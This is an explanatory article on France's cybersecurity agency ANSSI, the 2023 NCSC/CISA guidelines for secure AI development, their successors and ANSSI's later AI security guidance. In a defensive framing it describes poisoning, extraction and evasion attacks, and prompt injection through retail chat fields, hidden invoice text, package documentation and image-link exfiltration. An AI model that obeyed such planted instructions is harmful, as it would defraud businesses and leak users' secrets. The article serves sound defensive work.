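# France's cybersecurity agency and the 2023 guidelines for secure AI system development

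## What did France sign in November 2023, and how did it come to sign?

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, twenty pages of advice on how to protect artificial intelligence systems from attack. Agencies from 18 countries signed the document, including France's Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI).

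France created ANSSI in 2009 as its national authority for cybersecurity and cyberdefence. The agency is part of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates French security policy under the Prime Minister. In its activity report for 2023, ANSSI listed 634 staff and a budget of 29.8 million euros, excluding salaries. It helps protect the ministries and the "operators of vital importance", the companies and public bodies without which the state or the economy would stop working, and helps them respond to attacks. It also writes security guides and certifies products.

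### The attacks in question

ANSSI's overview page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, divides AI and cybersecurity into three areas. Cybersecurity *of* AI means protecting AI systems, which have the weaknesses of any information system plus some of their own. Cybersecurity *through* AI means using AI to help defenders work faster or automate part of their job. Cybersecurity *in the face of* AI means defending against attackers who use it, for instance to tailor an attack to its victim. The 2023 guidelines are about the first area and touch on the other two only in passing.

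ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of its vulnerabilities and their remedies, so as to guarantee three properties against an attacker: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the system) and availability (it works when people need it). This is the ordinary definition for any computer system, but in an AI system at least one component contains a model, which a learning algorithm has derived from training data. Because corrupting that data corrupts the model and the system that runs in production, ANSSI treats training as part of the finished product's supply chain.

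ANSSI considers only security "against an attacker", so if a chatbot invents a court case without being tricked into it, ANSSI treats the problem as one of safety (*sûreté de fonctionnement*) and leaves it out. It makes an exception for malfunctions that an attacker could exploit, as when a coding assistant writes vulnerable code that a developer then uses. The NCSC and CISA set nearly the same limit. They place tests for safety or fairness outside the scope of their guidelines, although their reading list includes a survey of catastrophic AI risks.

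Four kinds of attack come up throughout the subject:

- **Poisoning.** The attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns, or the user feedback that goes back into it. The model may then behave normally until it meets an input that the attacker has in mind.
- **Extraction.** The attacker gets secrets out of a model, either a working copy of the model itself or the data behind it. One way is to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; another is to send it many queries and study the answers.
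- **Evasion.** The attacker leaves the model as it is and crafts an input that it will misread. With images, some of these tricks exploit the cropping and resizing that happen before the model sees the picture.
- **Prompt injection.** The attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a message or a web page, and the model follows them instead of its operator's.

### From Chatham House to the launch

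The NCSC dates its public case for the guidelines to a speech that Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, gave in June 2023 at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Cameron (2023) compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, when people expected everyone online to behave well and gave little thought to security. Hostile states and criminals still exploit weaknesses from those years. "We cannot rely on our ability to retro-fit security," she said of AI. She proposed "secure by design", the principle that the maker of a product builds security in from the start and takes responsibility for it, instead of leaving it to customers. She presented this as the position of the United States and of the whole Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which does not include France.

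Two diplomatic efforts ran alongside the work on the guidelines. In the Hiroshima Process, the G7 governments, including France, drew up guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI. Then, on 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a post for the NCSC's blog, Claire W described the guidelines as complementary to the G7 code and said that the summit had stressed the secure by design approach. She also linked the guidelines to the voluntary commitments that American AI companies had given the White House that summer.

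It is harder to say how much the Hiroshima Process and the summit contributed to the guidelines. Claire W claimed that the guidelines fitted in with both, but not that either one ordered them. The dates also suggest that work on the guidelines began before the summit ended. They were published only 24 days later, which seems too short a time to draft such a text and clear it with agencies in 18 countries.

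The launch has two dates because the Americans released the document on Sunday 26 November and the British released it on Monday 27 November. The NCSC also held an event that Monday afternoon for 100 guests from industry and governments.

The published numbers also differ, though they describe the same list. CISA cited 23 organisations, which are the NCSC, CISA itself and 21 partners. Two of the partners are the US National Security Agency and the FBI, and the other 19 are agencies and ministries from outside the two lead countries, the UK and the US. The 18 countries are Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Estonia, Japan and Poland each supplied two bodies. The NCSC's press announcement lists only 22 signatories because it omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs,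 which does appear in the document.

### What a co-seal commits an agency to

In its 27 November announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC used the term "endorse and co-seal" for what the other countries did. An agency co-seals a document led by another agency by adding its own name and logo. This is a public endorsement with no legal force.

The agreement requires very little in practice. The guidelines are provided "as is", with a disclaimer of liability for any loss that their use might cause. Claire W promised regular reviews of the text, but only on behalf of the NCSC and CISA, so the co-sealers are not responsible for keeping it up to date. Reuters reporters Satter and Bartz (2023), in *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, described the agreement as non-binding and its recommendations as mostly general. Alejandro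 Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called it "an historic agreement that developers must invest in, protecting customers", but it does not oblige developers in France or anywhere else to do so.

An agency can do more than co-seal a paper. When CISA issued a general paper on secure by design software in October 2023, several agencies that co-sealed it also made promises. The head of Israel's cyber directorate said the directorate would encourage Israeli manufacturers to adopt the guidance, and a South Korean official announced a translation. The NCSC's November announcement has no such statement from ANSSI or any other partner. The NCSC quoted only two British and two American officials, so the lack of a French statement means little.

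### What the record shows of France's part

ANSSI's name in the lists of partners is the only direct evidence of its part in the guidelines. The NCSC wrote that it and CISA "developed" the text in cooperation with industry experts and the 21 other bodies. The disclaimer refers to "authoring organisations" but does not specify which ones wrote what. This wording is vague enough to fit an agency that redrafted whole paragraphs or one that received a final version and agreed to it.

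Weak, indirect evidence suggests that ANSSI played a small role. The NCSC and CISA thank 17 companies and research bodies for contributing, all American or British, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. The panel at the launch event included people from the British, American, Canadian and German cybersecurity agencies, but nobody from ANSSI. However, 14 of the 18 countries had no agency on that panel, and the list of contributors partly reflects where the large AI companies are.

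The reading list at the end of the guidelines includes three publications by the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, as well as work from Singapore, Australia and the EU's own cybersecurity agency, but nothing from ANSSI. If any agency on the continent influenced the text, the BSI is a better candidate than ANSSI. The most likely reason for ANSSI's absence from the list is that it had little to offer yet. The bibliography attached to its 2023 report has guides on remote working, Microsoft's Active Directory and video surveillance, but none on securing AI. Machine learning does appear in its research papers that year, but as a tool, for example for recovering secrets from the physical signals that a chip gives off.

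ANSSI had also not co-sealed either edition of the secure by design paper, whose principles the November guidelines urge AI developers to follow. According to CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023), the three American bodies issued the first edition in April 2023 with agencies from Australia, Canada, the UK, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The October edition added Czechia, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and a network of response teams from the Americas. By signing the November guidelines, ANSSI indirectly endorsed principles it had not signed a month earlier.

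Like France, Chile, Estonia, Italy, Nigeria and Poland had no agency of their own on the October list and joined in November. France and Italy were the only G7 members missing in October, and once both had signed, the NCSC announced that the partners included "all members of the G7". France may have signed because the UK or the US wanted a complete G7, but no document records such a request. The lists would look the same if ANSSI had simply cared more about AI than about software in general.

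### Silence at home

French official publications contain very little about how France came to sign. ANSSI's report on 2023, dated March 2024, covers the Rugby World Cup, preparations for the Paris Olympics, new EU rules on network security and the opening of an office in Rennes, but it mentions neither the guidelines nor artificial intelligence. The emerging technology it does discuss is the quantum computer, as a threat to encryption. The partnerships section of its bibliography, where a document with 23 names on it would naturally belong, lists only a joint report with the BSI on checking people's identity remotely.

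The *Rapport d'activité 2023* of the SGDSN, which oversees the agency, gives no more detail about the signing. It opens with a chronology of the year that includes minor events, such as the launch on 4 December of an online platform called "Je clique ou pas ?" ("Do I click or not?"). The chronology lists the inauguration in Rennes on 22 November and a meeting of the cyber crisis centre on 23 November, but nothing on 26 or 27 November. Elsewhere, the report mentions AI a few times, as something that makes disinformation more believable and as one of several technologies with implications for French sovereignty. The chronology also records that the deputy secretary-general travelled to London in March and to the United States in December, but the SGDSN does not connect either trip with AI.

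Annual reports leave out a great deal, and 2023 was a busy year for both ANSSI and the SGDSN. ANSSI may have posted a short notice when the guidelines came out, but no French statement from that November explaining the decision has come to light, nor has any French press report of one. It is therefore unclear whether ANSSI commented on a draft, whether its director, Vincent Strubel, could agree on his own authority or had to ask the SGDSN or the Prime Minister's office, and why France agreed to sign. The reports suggest only that neither body counted the signature among its achievements for the year.

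ActuIA's *ANSSI*, a profile of the agency on a French trade site, credits it with a "crucial role" in establishing the guidelines, but this claim should be treated with caution because the profile offers no evidence for it. ANSSI's own account is more modest. By February 2025 the agency was using the guidelines as the basis for a risk analysis, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which describes them as the product of a collaboration with over 20 international organisations and names CISA and the NCSC as the authors in a footnote.

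## What do the guidelines ask of developers?

NCSC and CISA make 17 recommendations across four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Most describe good practice as if the organisation already followed it, for example "You treat logs as sensitive data". Readers have to compare these descriptions with their own organisation and decide how much is missing.

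### Who carries the duty

The agencies address the "provider", the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and brings it into use under its own name. The EU's AI Act, still a draft in November 2023, defined a provider in almost the same words. The agencies wrote mainly for providers whose systems use models hosted by an organisation or accessed through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The guidelines cover all machine learning, but not systems that follow hand-written rules.

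The duty falls on the provider because users can rarely see or judge the risks. A customer using a shop's chat window does not know which model the shop uses or what data went into it. A company that builds on somebody else's model is often in the same position, so NCSC and CISA count it as a user too. They want the maker of each component to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. If the maker cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users about the risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

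Suppose a retailer downloads an openly available language model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on past customer conversations, and turns it into a customer-service assistant that can read orders and issue refunds. The retailer is a user of the downloaded model and the provider of the assistant. In principle the model's publisher should look after the retailer's security, but a publisher who gives a model away may offer no contract and no support. The retailer then has to do most of the work itself. It should also treat the risks as critical, as the agencies advise wherever a compromised system could leak confidential data or badly disrupt a business.

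### Secure design

At the design stage, senior leaders should understand the threats to AI systems, data scientists should keep up with them, and developers should have training in secure coding. Users also need guidance on the particular risks of AI.

The agencies also ask for threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how they would do it, and what harm would follow for users, the organisation and society. The provider should record its decisions and plan for the threat to grow as AI systems become more valuable targets. The retailer's attackers would mostly want money or other people's order histories, and the chat window is their easiest way in. A fraudster could carry out a prompt injection by typing a message that looks like an instruction from a manager, or by leaving one in the "reason for return" field for the assistant to read later.

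The longest of the 17 guidelines is to design for security as well as functionality and performance, and it starts with whether the task needs AI. The retailer could use the model for the conversation and an ordinary program to decide whether an order qualifies for a refund. If an AI component can trigger actions, the provider should restrict them, with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. The provider should also limit access to what each user or component needs ("least privilege"). The assistant might then see only the orders of the customer who has logged in and refund only the card used for the purchase, with an employee approving refunds above a set amount. With these limits, a fraudster could still inject a prompt but would gain very little.

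NCSC and CISA mention prompt injection by name only once, in the introduction to the guidelines, and cover restrictions on a system's actions in a single bullet point. For an assistant that handles money, that bullet point is probably the most valuable advice in the document.

The same guideline covers imported models. A file of model weights can carry hidden code that runs on the retailer's computers when somebody loads it, so the agencies tell providers to treat such files as untrusted third-party code, scan them and open them in isolation. Providers should also examine the security of outside suppliers, control what data leaves for external services, and check the data and user feedback that go into a model. Outputs should not give an attacker more detail than users need. Secure settings should be the default, and users should have to opt in to riskier functions.

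The last design guideline concerns the choice of model. The provider weighs the model's complexity, its fit with the task, the quality and sensitivity of its training data, and the origin of its components. It also considers techniques such as adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs to teach it to handle them. The agencies note that a simpler model may be preferable because its outputs are easier to interpret. The retailer does not need a model that can also write software or analyse video, and those extra abilities would give an attacker more possible ways to attack it.

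### Secure development

This part of the guidelines starts with suppliers. Providers should hold them to the standards they already apply to other software, and follow their existing risk policies if a supplier cannot comply. They should have an alternative ready for any system the business cannot do without. The retailer can hardly impose terms on the publisher of a free model, so its main protection is to pick a well-documented model from a source it can verify, and to keep enough staff to take over the queue.

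The provider should then identify and protect its assets. These include the model, its training data, prompts, user feedback, logs and test results, some of which describe the system's weaknesses. The provider should know where each asset is, track versions, and be able to restore a known good state. It should also control what data the AI can access, and handle the AI's output according to the sensitivity of the material used to produce it.

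Version control is the retailer's best remedy for poisoning. If somebody slips fake conversations into the fine-tuning data, so that customers who use a certain phrase always get a refund, the retailer can compare versions, find the change and restore the earlier model.

Documentation should cover where the training data came from, what the system is for, its guardrails and likely failures, how long the provider keeps data, and how often it should review the system. The agencies suggest formats such as model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) and software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a product's components. They also want developers to record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. By checking the hash, the retailer can confirm that it has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher's training data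 was clean.

The fourth development guideline covers "technical debt", the problems that engineering shortcuts cause later. The agencies expect AI developers to build up a lot of it because they work fast and have few settled protocols. They ask developers to track it from the start. If the retailer launches with one password shared by the test assistant and the live refund system, it should record the shortcut and fix it before somebody finds the password.

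### Secure deployment

The NCSC and CISA ask providers to control access to their APIs, models, data and training pipelines, in both research and live use, and to separate the environments that hold sensitive code or data. For the retailer, this means an intruder who gets into the public website should not be able to reach the fine-tuning data from there.

A separate guideline covers protecting the model against extraction. The provider needs ordinary security for the model files and controls on the query interface. It should also compute and share hashes or digital signatures of those files as soon as training ends, so that other systems can detect tampering.

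The retailer's fine-tuned model is more sensitive than the original, which is free to download, because it was trained on customers' conversations and might repeat parts of them. Limiting the number of queries would make personal data harder to extract, as would removing names and addresses before training. For very sensitive data, the agencies mention differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide any one person's contribution, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. They warn that firm mathematical guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply.

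Because some incidents are inevitable, the provider should have response plans for different scenarios, offline backups of critical resources and staff trained to handle AI incidents. It should also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. A sensible plan for the retailer would let staff switch off refunds within minutes while the assistant keeps answering questions about deliveries.

The guidelines ask developers to release a system only after security testing, such as benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The retailer's red team would try to get a refund for an order that never existed, or to read a stranger's address, in order to find working prompt injections before fraudsters do. The agencies set no pass mark, so if one attempt in 500 succeeds, the retailer has to decide whether that is good enough.

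The final guideline at this stage is to "make it easy for users to do the right things". Ideally, the most secure setting is the only option. Providers should explain the system's limits, say which parts of security are the user's job, and disclose whether employees read conversations or use them for retraining. They should also prevent malicious use.

### Secure operation and maintenance

Once the assistant is live, the provider measures its outputs and performance to detect sudden and gradual changes. Some are harmless drift, as when customers start asking about a new product, and others are signs of an intrusion. A jump in refunds, for example, may mean that a prompt that tricks the assistant into granting them is circulating on a forum.

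Providers should also monitor inputs, within the limits of privacy law, by logging queries and prompts so that they can investigate misuse later. They may add tools that detect unusual or hostile inputs. If the retailer lets customers send photographs of damaged goods, such tools could help against evasion, since a fraudster might alter a picture in ways that affect the model's output but that people wouldn't notice.

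The agencies want updates to be automatic by default. They also want providers to test major updates as if they were new versions, because changing the data, the model or even the prompt can alter how the system behaves. For example, rewording the assistant's standing instructions to make it friendlier might also make it more likely to pay. Retraining on customer ratings also calls for caution, because fraudsters could submit ratings in bulk to poison the next version.

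Lastly, providers should share what they learn with industry, academia and governments, allow security researchers to look for and report vulnerabilities, and publish bulletins when needed. A trick that works on one retailer's assistant will probably work on others that use the same model.

### Criticisms and replies

On the day of the British launch, SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" and "the barest of outlines", but also a useful basis for a company's own security manual. The criticism is partly fair, since access controls, backups, logs and supplier checks would appear in a guide to any kind of software. Fewer of the recommendations are specific to AI. These include treating model weights as untrusted code, treating user feedback as a possible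 means of attack, and treating a new prompt as a new release.

Practitioners found more substance in the guidelines. In NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2023), Chris Anley, the security company's chief scientist, wrote that the guidelines define specific actions and describe problems the company was already finding in practice, including leaks of training data, poisoning and remote code execution. This does not really contradict the first criticism, since companies often neglect measures that everyone agrees are sensible.

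A more serious weakness is that the guidelines give no way to measure compliance. NCSC and CISA ask for "appropriate" controls and "effective" evaluation without saying how many queries are too many, how often a provider should review its threat model, or what test result should block a release. No agency checks whether anyone complies. Satter and Bartz described the agreement as one of a series of government initiatives on AI, "few of which carry teeth".

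The guidelines refer readers to the NCSC's *Principles for the Security of Machine Learning* for more detail on choosing a model, but that guidance has a similar problem. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares approaches and classes the principles as highly dependent on the assessor and lacking rules that a computer could execute. The paper proposes a rule-based alternative, so its comparison may be biased, but two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether the retailer's query limits are "appropriate".

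The agencies said they wanted agreement on the basics. TechRepublic reported that Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, described the guidelines as a step towards a "truly global, common understanding" of the risks and remedies. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, told Satter and Bartz that the number of signatures mattered because countries were affirming for the first time that AI "should not just be about cool features" and speed to market.

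A common baseline can also acquire some legal force indirectly. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) that many US laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security without defining it for AI, and that regulators might use the guidelines to define it. The firm cited no case in which this had happened.

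### From guidelines to a European standard

Later documents are a better test of whether the guidelines became a baseline. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, explicitly builds on the guidelines. In a consultation the previous summer, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan to write a code and then turn it into a global standard. The code is voluntary, but it has 13 principles with numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. It divides the work between developers, system operators and data custodians. The retailer would be a developer because it adapts a model, and a system operator because it deploys one.

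In April 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), in Sophia Antipolis in the south of France, issued a technical specification based on the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 trackable items under the specification's 13 principles. National standards bodies then approved a revised version through a three-month procedure, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. It became a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

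ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) clearly draws on the 2023 guidelines. It cites them under seven of its 13 principles, and its list of what documentation should contain matches theirs nearly word for word. Both the British code and the ETSI standard add a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, when developers and operators must securely delete data and configuration details. The 2023 guidelines mention decommissioning in only a few words, under technical debt.

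The code and the standard make several of the duties easier to check. To conform, the retailer would have to keep an inventory of its assets, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, run its own evaluations of the downloaded model, and tell customers before it updates the assistant. An auditor can check whether it has done these things, and ETSI names a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformance. The standard still sets no numerical thresholds, and calls for "proportionate protections" for confidential weights, for example.

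The reply that the guidelines are a shared baseline is therefore fairly convincing, though not all the evidence for it is independent. The British government was behind both the guidelines and the code, so the code mostly shows that the government kept to its own policy. Approval by other countries' standards bodies is better evidence of wider agreement.

Companies did not necessarily change their behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, concluded that governments, AI laboratories and large companies had yet to adopt systematic practices for AI security. Its contributors ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits.

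The code remains voluntary in Britain. The government promised to update it to match ETSI's text, but the web page that hosts it, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), showed no update in May 2026. In October 2026, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would consider stronger legal protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including the reporting of serious AI incidents.

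### The EU AI Act and the promised reviews

Unlike the guidelines, the EU's AI Act is legally binding on providers in France. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand attacks including data poisoning and adversarial inputs. It also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their infrastructure. However, the Act covers fewer systems than the guidelines, and its duties take effect in stages, with those for high-risk systems last. The retailer's assistant would probably fall outside both groups, so the guidelines would recommend more for its security than the Act's security rules require.

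Conforming to ETSI's standard is also no substitute for complying with the Act. ETSI notes that its "developers" can be "providers" under the Act, but the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard.

No revised edition of the guidelines appears to have been published in the three years since Claire W promised that the NCSC and CISA would review them regularly. The copy on the website of the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), one of the co-signatories, still listed 27 November 2023 as its last update in April 2026, and ETSI still cited the 2023 text when it adopted its standard. The agencies may have reviewed the guidelines and found nothing to change, but neither has published a review.

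## What has ANSSI written on AI security since?

ANSSI went on to write its own guidance, while the NCSC and CISA left their 2023 text unchanged. Between April 2024 and August 2025, ANSSI published a guide to generative AI, two papers with the BSI and a risk analysis for the AI summit in Paris. It added two guides in the autumn of 2026. All of this guidance is voluntary, like the 2023 guidelines, but it is more specific, and much more of it is for organisations that use other people's models.

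### The generative AI guide

ANSSI published *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* on 29 April 2024, five months after the guidelines. Its 35 recommendations are for companies and public bodies that want to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, to summarise documents, answer questions or write code. The guide covers the architecture of these systems and leaves data quality, ethics and privacy to other bodies. In it, ANSSI also mentions that it co-signed the NCSC's paper in November 2023, a fact missing from the annual reports for that year. ANSSI does not name CISA in that sentence, and none of the 35 recommendations cites the guidelines.

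ANSSI uses three phases, while the NCSC and CISA use four stages. In training, developers build or adapt the model; in deployment, they integrate and test it; in production, people use it. Retraining starts the cycle again. ANSSI has no design phase, but it wants a risk analysis before training begins.

Each phase may have its own machines, staff and contractors. A company might train a model in a public cloud and then run it on its own premises. ANSSI therefore recommends a separate environment for each phase, with its own network, servers, storage and accounts, so that a password stolen from a developer can't be used to get into the live system. It also recommends separating the live system from the company's other applications. The graphics processors that run a model may hold sensitive data while they work, so ANSSI recommends that two models share a processor only if they are equally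 sensitive and have the same security requirements. The 2023 guidelines also recommend separate environments for sensitive code and data, but in far less detail.

Some of ANSSI's strictest advice concerns training data, because a neural network cannot restrict parts of that data to certain users, as a database can with files. It also sometimes "regurgitates" text close to the data. ANSSI therefore tells organisations to assume that anyone with access to a model could get at the data behind it, and to train the model only on what its users may see. Restricted documents can go in a separate database, from which the system fetches relevant passages for each question. With suitable tools, this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the system enforce each user's access rights.

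ANSSI also strongly advises against retraining a model in production, because a model that learns continuously from what users type is easier to poison. The organisation should instead select and test the new data, retrain the model in the training environment and take it through all three phases again.

The guidelines cover restricting an AI system's actions in a single bullet point, and ANSSI goes much further. It says an AI system should not automatically carry out critical actions, such as making bank transactions, publishing content, creating privileged accounts or changing firewall rules. A person has to approve these actions because LLMs can answer the same question differently each time and sometimes make things up. ANSSI also wants organisations to limit or even prohibit automated actions by any system that reads uncontrolled material, such as emails or web pages. Such material can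 contain an "indirect" prompt injection, which reaches the model without the attacker using the system.

The retailer would have to redesign its customer-service assistant. It fine-tuned the model on past customer conversations, but ANSSI recommends that services open to the public use models trained only on publicly available data. The assistant also pays small refunds by itself, based on what strangers type. An employee would probably have to approve those, although the retailer could argue that a five-euro refund is not critical.

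ANSSI also recommends that organisations forbid the "pickle" file format for models, because it allows hidden code, and that they have a way to keep working if the AI fails. If they put sensitive data in a public cloud, they should choose a host with SecNumCloud, ANSSI's own security qualification. Employees should never enter sensitive data into ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepL or similar public services.

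These measures could be expensive. Three separate environments and dedicated processors are realistic for a ministry or a bank, but much less so for a company with 30 employees. ANSSI offers no reduced version for small organisations, but it does say that measures should depend on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system, which gives a small company some room to do less.

### Coding assistants

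The April 2024 guide also covers AI-written code. Its strictest rule is that developers should not have AI write whole blocks of code for critical modules, meaning those that handle encryption, access rights or sensitive data. ANSSI and BSI's *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) addresses the same subject for managers and professional developers. Announcing the paper on 4 October, ANSSI (2024) predicted that coding assistants would become indispensable to software development.

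ANSSI and the BSI expected AI coding assistants to write repetitive code, find bugs, draft tests and explain unfamiliar programs to new employees. They also hoped that assistants would one day translate programs from old languages such as Cobol, which fewer and fewer people can maintain. They were less sure that assistants made developers more productive. In a survey by a company that sells an assistant, developers who accepted more of its suggestions felt more productive, but another study found no significant time savings. The agencies called for an independent study of the question.

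Most of the paper is about risks. Developers may paste passwords or confidential code into a tool whose owner uses them for training. They may also trust an answer because it reads well. The agencies cite research from New York University that found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs assistants produced.

Programmers download ready-made pieces of code, called packages, from public repositories. An assistant may recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker who notices the invented name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for developers to install it. In another study that ANSSI and the BSI cite, researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples, which imported 2.23 million packages. Of these, 19.7% did not exist.

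The New York researchers published their figure in 2022, and the package study tested models from 2024 or earlier, so neither figure is much use to a manager assessing the tools of 2026. But the package attack would still work if models invented names much less often, because the attacker needs only one invented name that comes up often enough.

Coding assistants are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions in a package's documentation, and an assistant that reads them may suggest malicious code. It may also produce an image link that contains a secret from the developer's project. When the image loads, the secret is sent to the attacker's server. ANSSI and the BSI hold assistant providers mainly responsible for preventing this, for instance by displaying images only from trusted sources. Customers should ask their provider what it has done.

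Managers at customer companies should start with a risk analysis, offer approved tools so that employees do not turn to private accounts, and enlarge their security teams if developers produce more code. A list of permitted packages and an isolated development environment limit the damage from a bad suggestion. With an SBOM, the company can check later whether it used a package that turned out to be dangerous. The paper has no equivalent of the April guide's rule on critical modules, and neither agency explains why.

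ANSSI and the BSI want developers to check all code that AI assistants generate and be able to reproduce it. This gets harder as the assistants write more of the code, and larger security teams only partly solve the problem.

The paper fills a gap in the 2023 guidelines, which are about building AI systems. They are of little use to a company whose programmers use an AI assistant but whose software contains no AI. Campus Cyber, a hub for the French cybersecurity industry, drew on both of ANSSI's 2024 documents for its own guide to putting AI security into practice.

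### The risk analysis for the Paris summit

ANSSI prepared *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Foreign agencies co-signed the English version. The French version, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), credits experts from five French institutions, including the data protection authority CNIL and the computing research institute Inria. ANSSI presented the analysis on 7 February at a scientific conference in the run-up to the summit.

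The analysis builds on the 2023 guidelines, but it starts from what could go wrong instead of the stages of development. ANSSI describes five scenarios:

1. An attacker breaks into the infrastructure that hosts or manages the AI system, through the same weaknesses as in any other computer system.
2. An attacker gets in through a supplier, for example by tampering with an open-source library that many AI systems use.
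3. An attacker moves from the AI system into other systems connected to it, perhaps by indirect prompt injection. This is most dangerous where the AI is connected to industrial equipment.
4. People and organisations fail. Employees trust the system too much, use chatbots without the IT department's approval ("shadow AI"), or can no longer do the work themselves when the AI breaks down.
5. The system gives wrong answers because an attacker has corrupted its training data. ANSSI thinks this takes a lot of effort but could be particularly dangerous with images used in medicine or physical security.

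Only the last scenario depends on an attack on the learning process. The fourth can happen without an attacker, although ANSSI elsewhere defines AI security as protection against attackers. The list helps a company check that it has not forgotten anything, but it is less useful for deciding where to spend money first, because ANSSI gives no probabilities and describes no real incidents.

ANSSI advises organisations to match an AI system's autonomy to the risk analysis, business needs and the importance of the actions involved. The 2024 guide mainly distinguished critical actions from all others, while the 2025 analysis allows more gradations. For example, a hospital might let a model sort appointment requests by itself, have a nurse confirm its ranking of emergency patients, and give the model no access to drug pumps. ANSSI also wants organisations to know where their computing power, models,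 software and data come from, and to keep only the connections between the AI and other systems that the task requires.

An appendix has 13 questions for self-assessment and a longer checklist of actions. Many of the actions, such as using secure file formats and having a way to work without AI, briefly repeat the 2024 guide. The questions are more revealing because several would occur only to a customer, such as whether its suppliers are financially healthy, whether its contract lets it get its data back, whether it could transfer that data in time, and whether a malfunction could endanger the organisation. The NCSC and CISA had told providers to examine their suppliers' security, but good security doesn't prevent a supplier from going bankrupt.

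The last part is for policy-makers, whom the 2023 guidelines hardly address. ANSSI asks them to support research, to develop ways of evaluating and certifying AI security, and to get cybersecurity agencies talking to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, among other things. The work of the agencies and institutes overlaps. For example, both have reason to investigate if somebody can trick a model into helping with a cyberattack. ANSSI wants them to share information about new threats and to define clearly who is responsible for what, but it does not propose how to divide the responsibilities.

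On 11 February 2025, ANSSI also held a crisis exercise with Campus Cyber for nearly 250 participants. According to its published lessons (ANSSI, 2025), the exercise had two scenarios, both about compromised AI supply chains, and 11 questions to guide the discussion.

### Zero trust for language models

Once logged in to a traditional company network, a person or program can often reach much of it. A zero trust design starts from the assumption that an attacker has already got in. According to NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, the German agency sees giving every entity in the infrastructure minimal rights as the core of the approach.

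ANSSI and the BSI applied this idea to LLMs in a joint paper subtitled *Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems*, which ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates to 11 August 2025. An agentic system, or agent, is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering questions. The paper's entry in the AI policy catalogue of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, lists six principles: authentication and authorisation; input and output restrictions; sandboxing; monitoring, reporting and controlling; threat intelligence; and awareness.

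Suppose the retailer gives its accounts department an agent that reads suppliers' emails and prepares payments. A fraudster sends an invoice and adds, in white text on a white background so that people won't see it, that the supplier has a new bank account. The principles could help protect the retailer in the following ways.

The first measures are authentication and authorisation. The agent would have its own account, with permission to read one mailbox and draft payments, but not to change bank details or release money. This would probably stop the fraud even if every other measure failed. Input restrictions could remove the invisible text before the model reads the invoice. Output restrictions could limit the agent to filling in a form with an invoice number and an amount, so it could not pass on a new account number.

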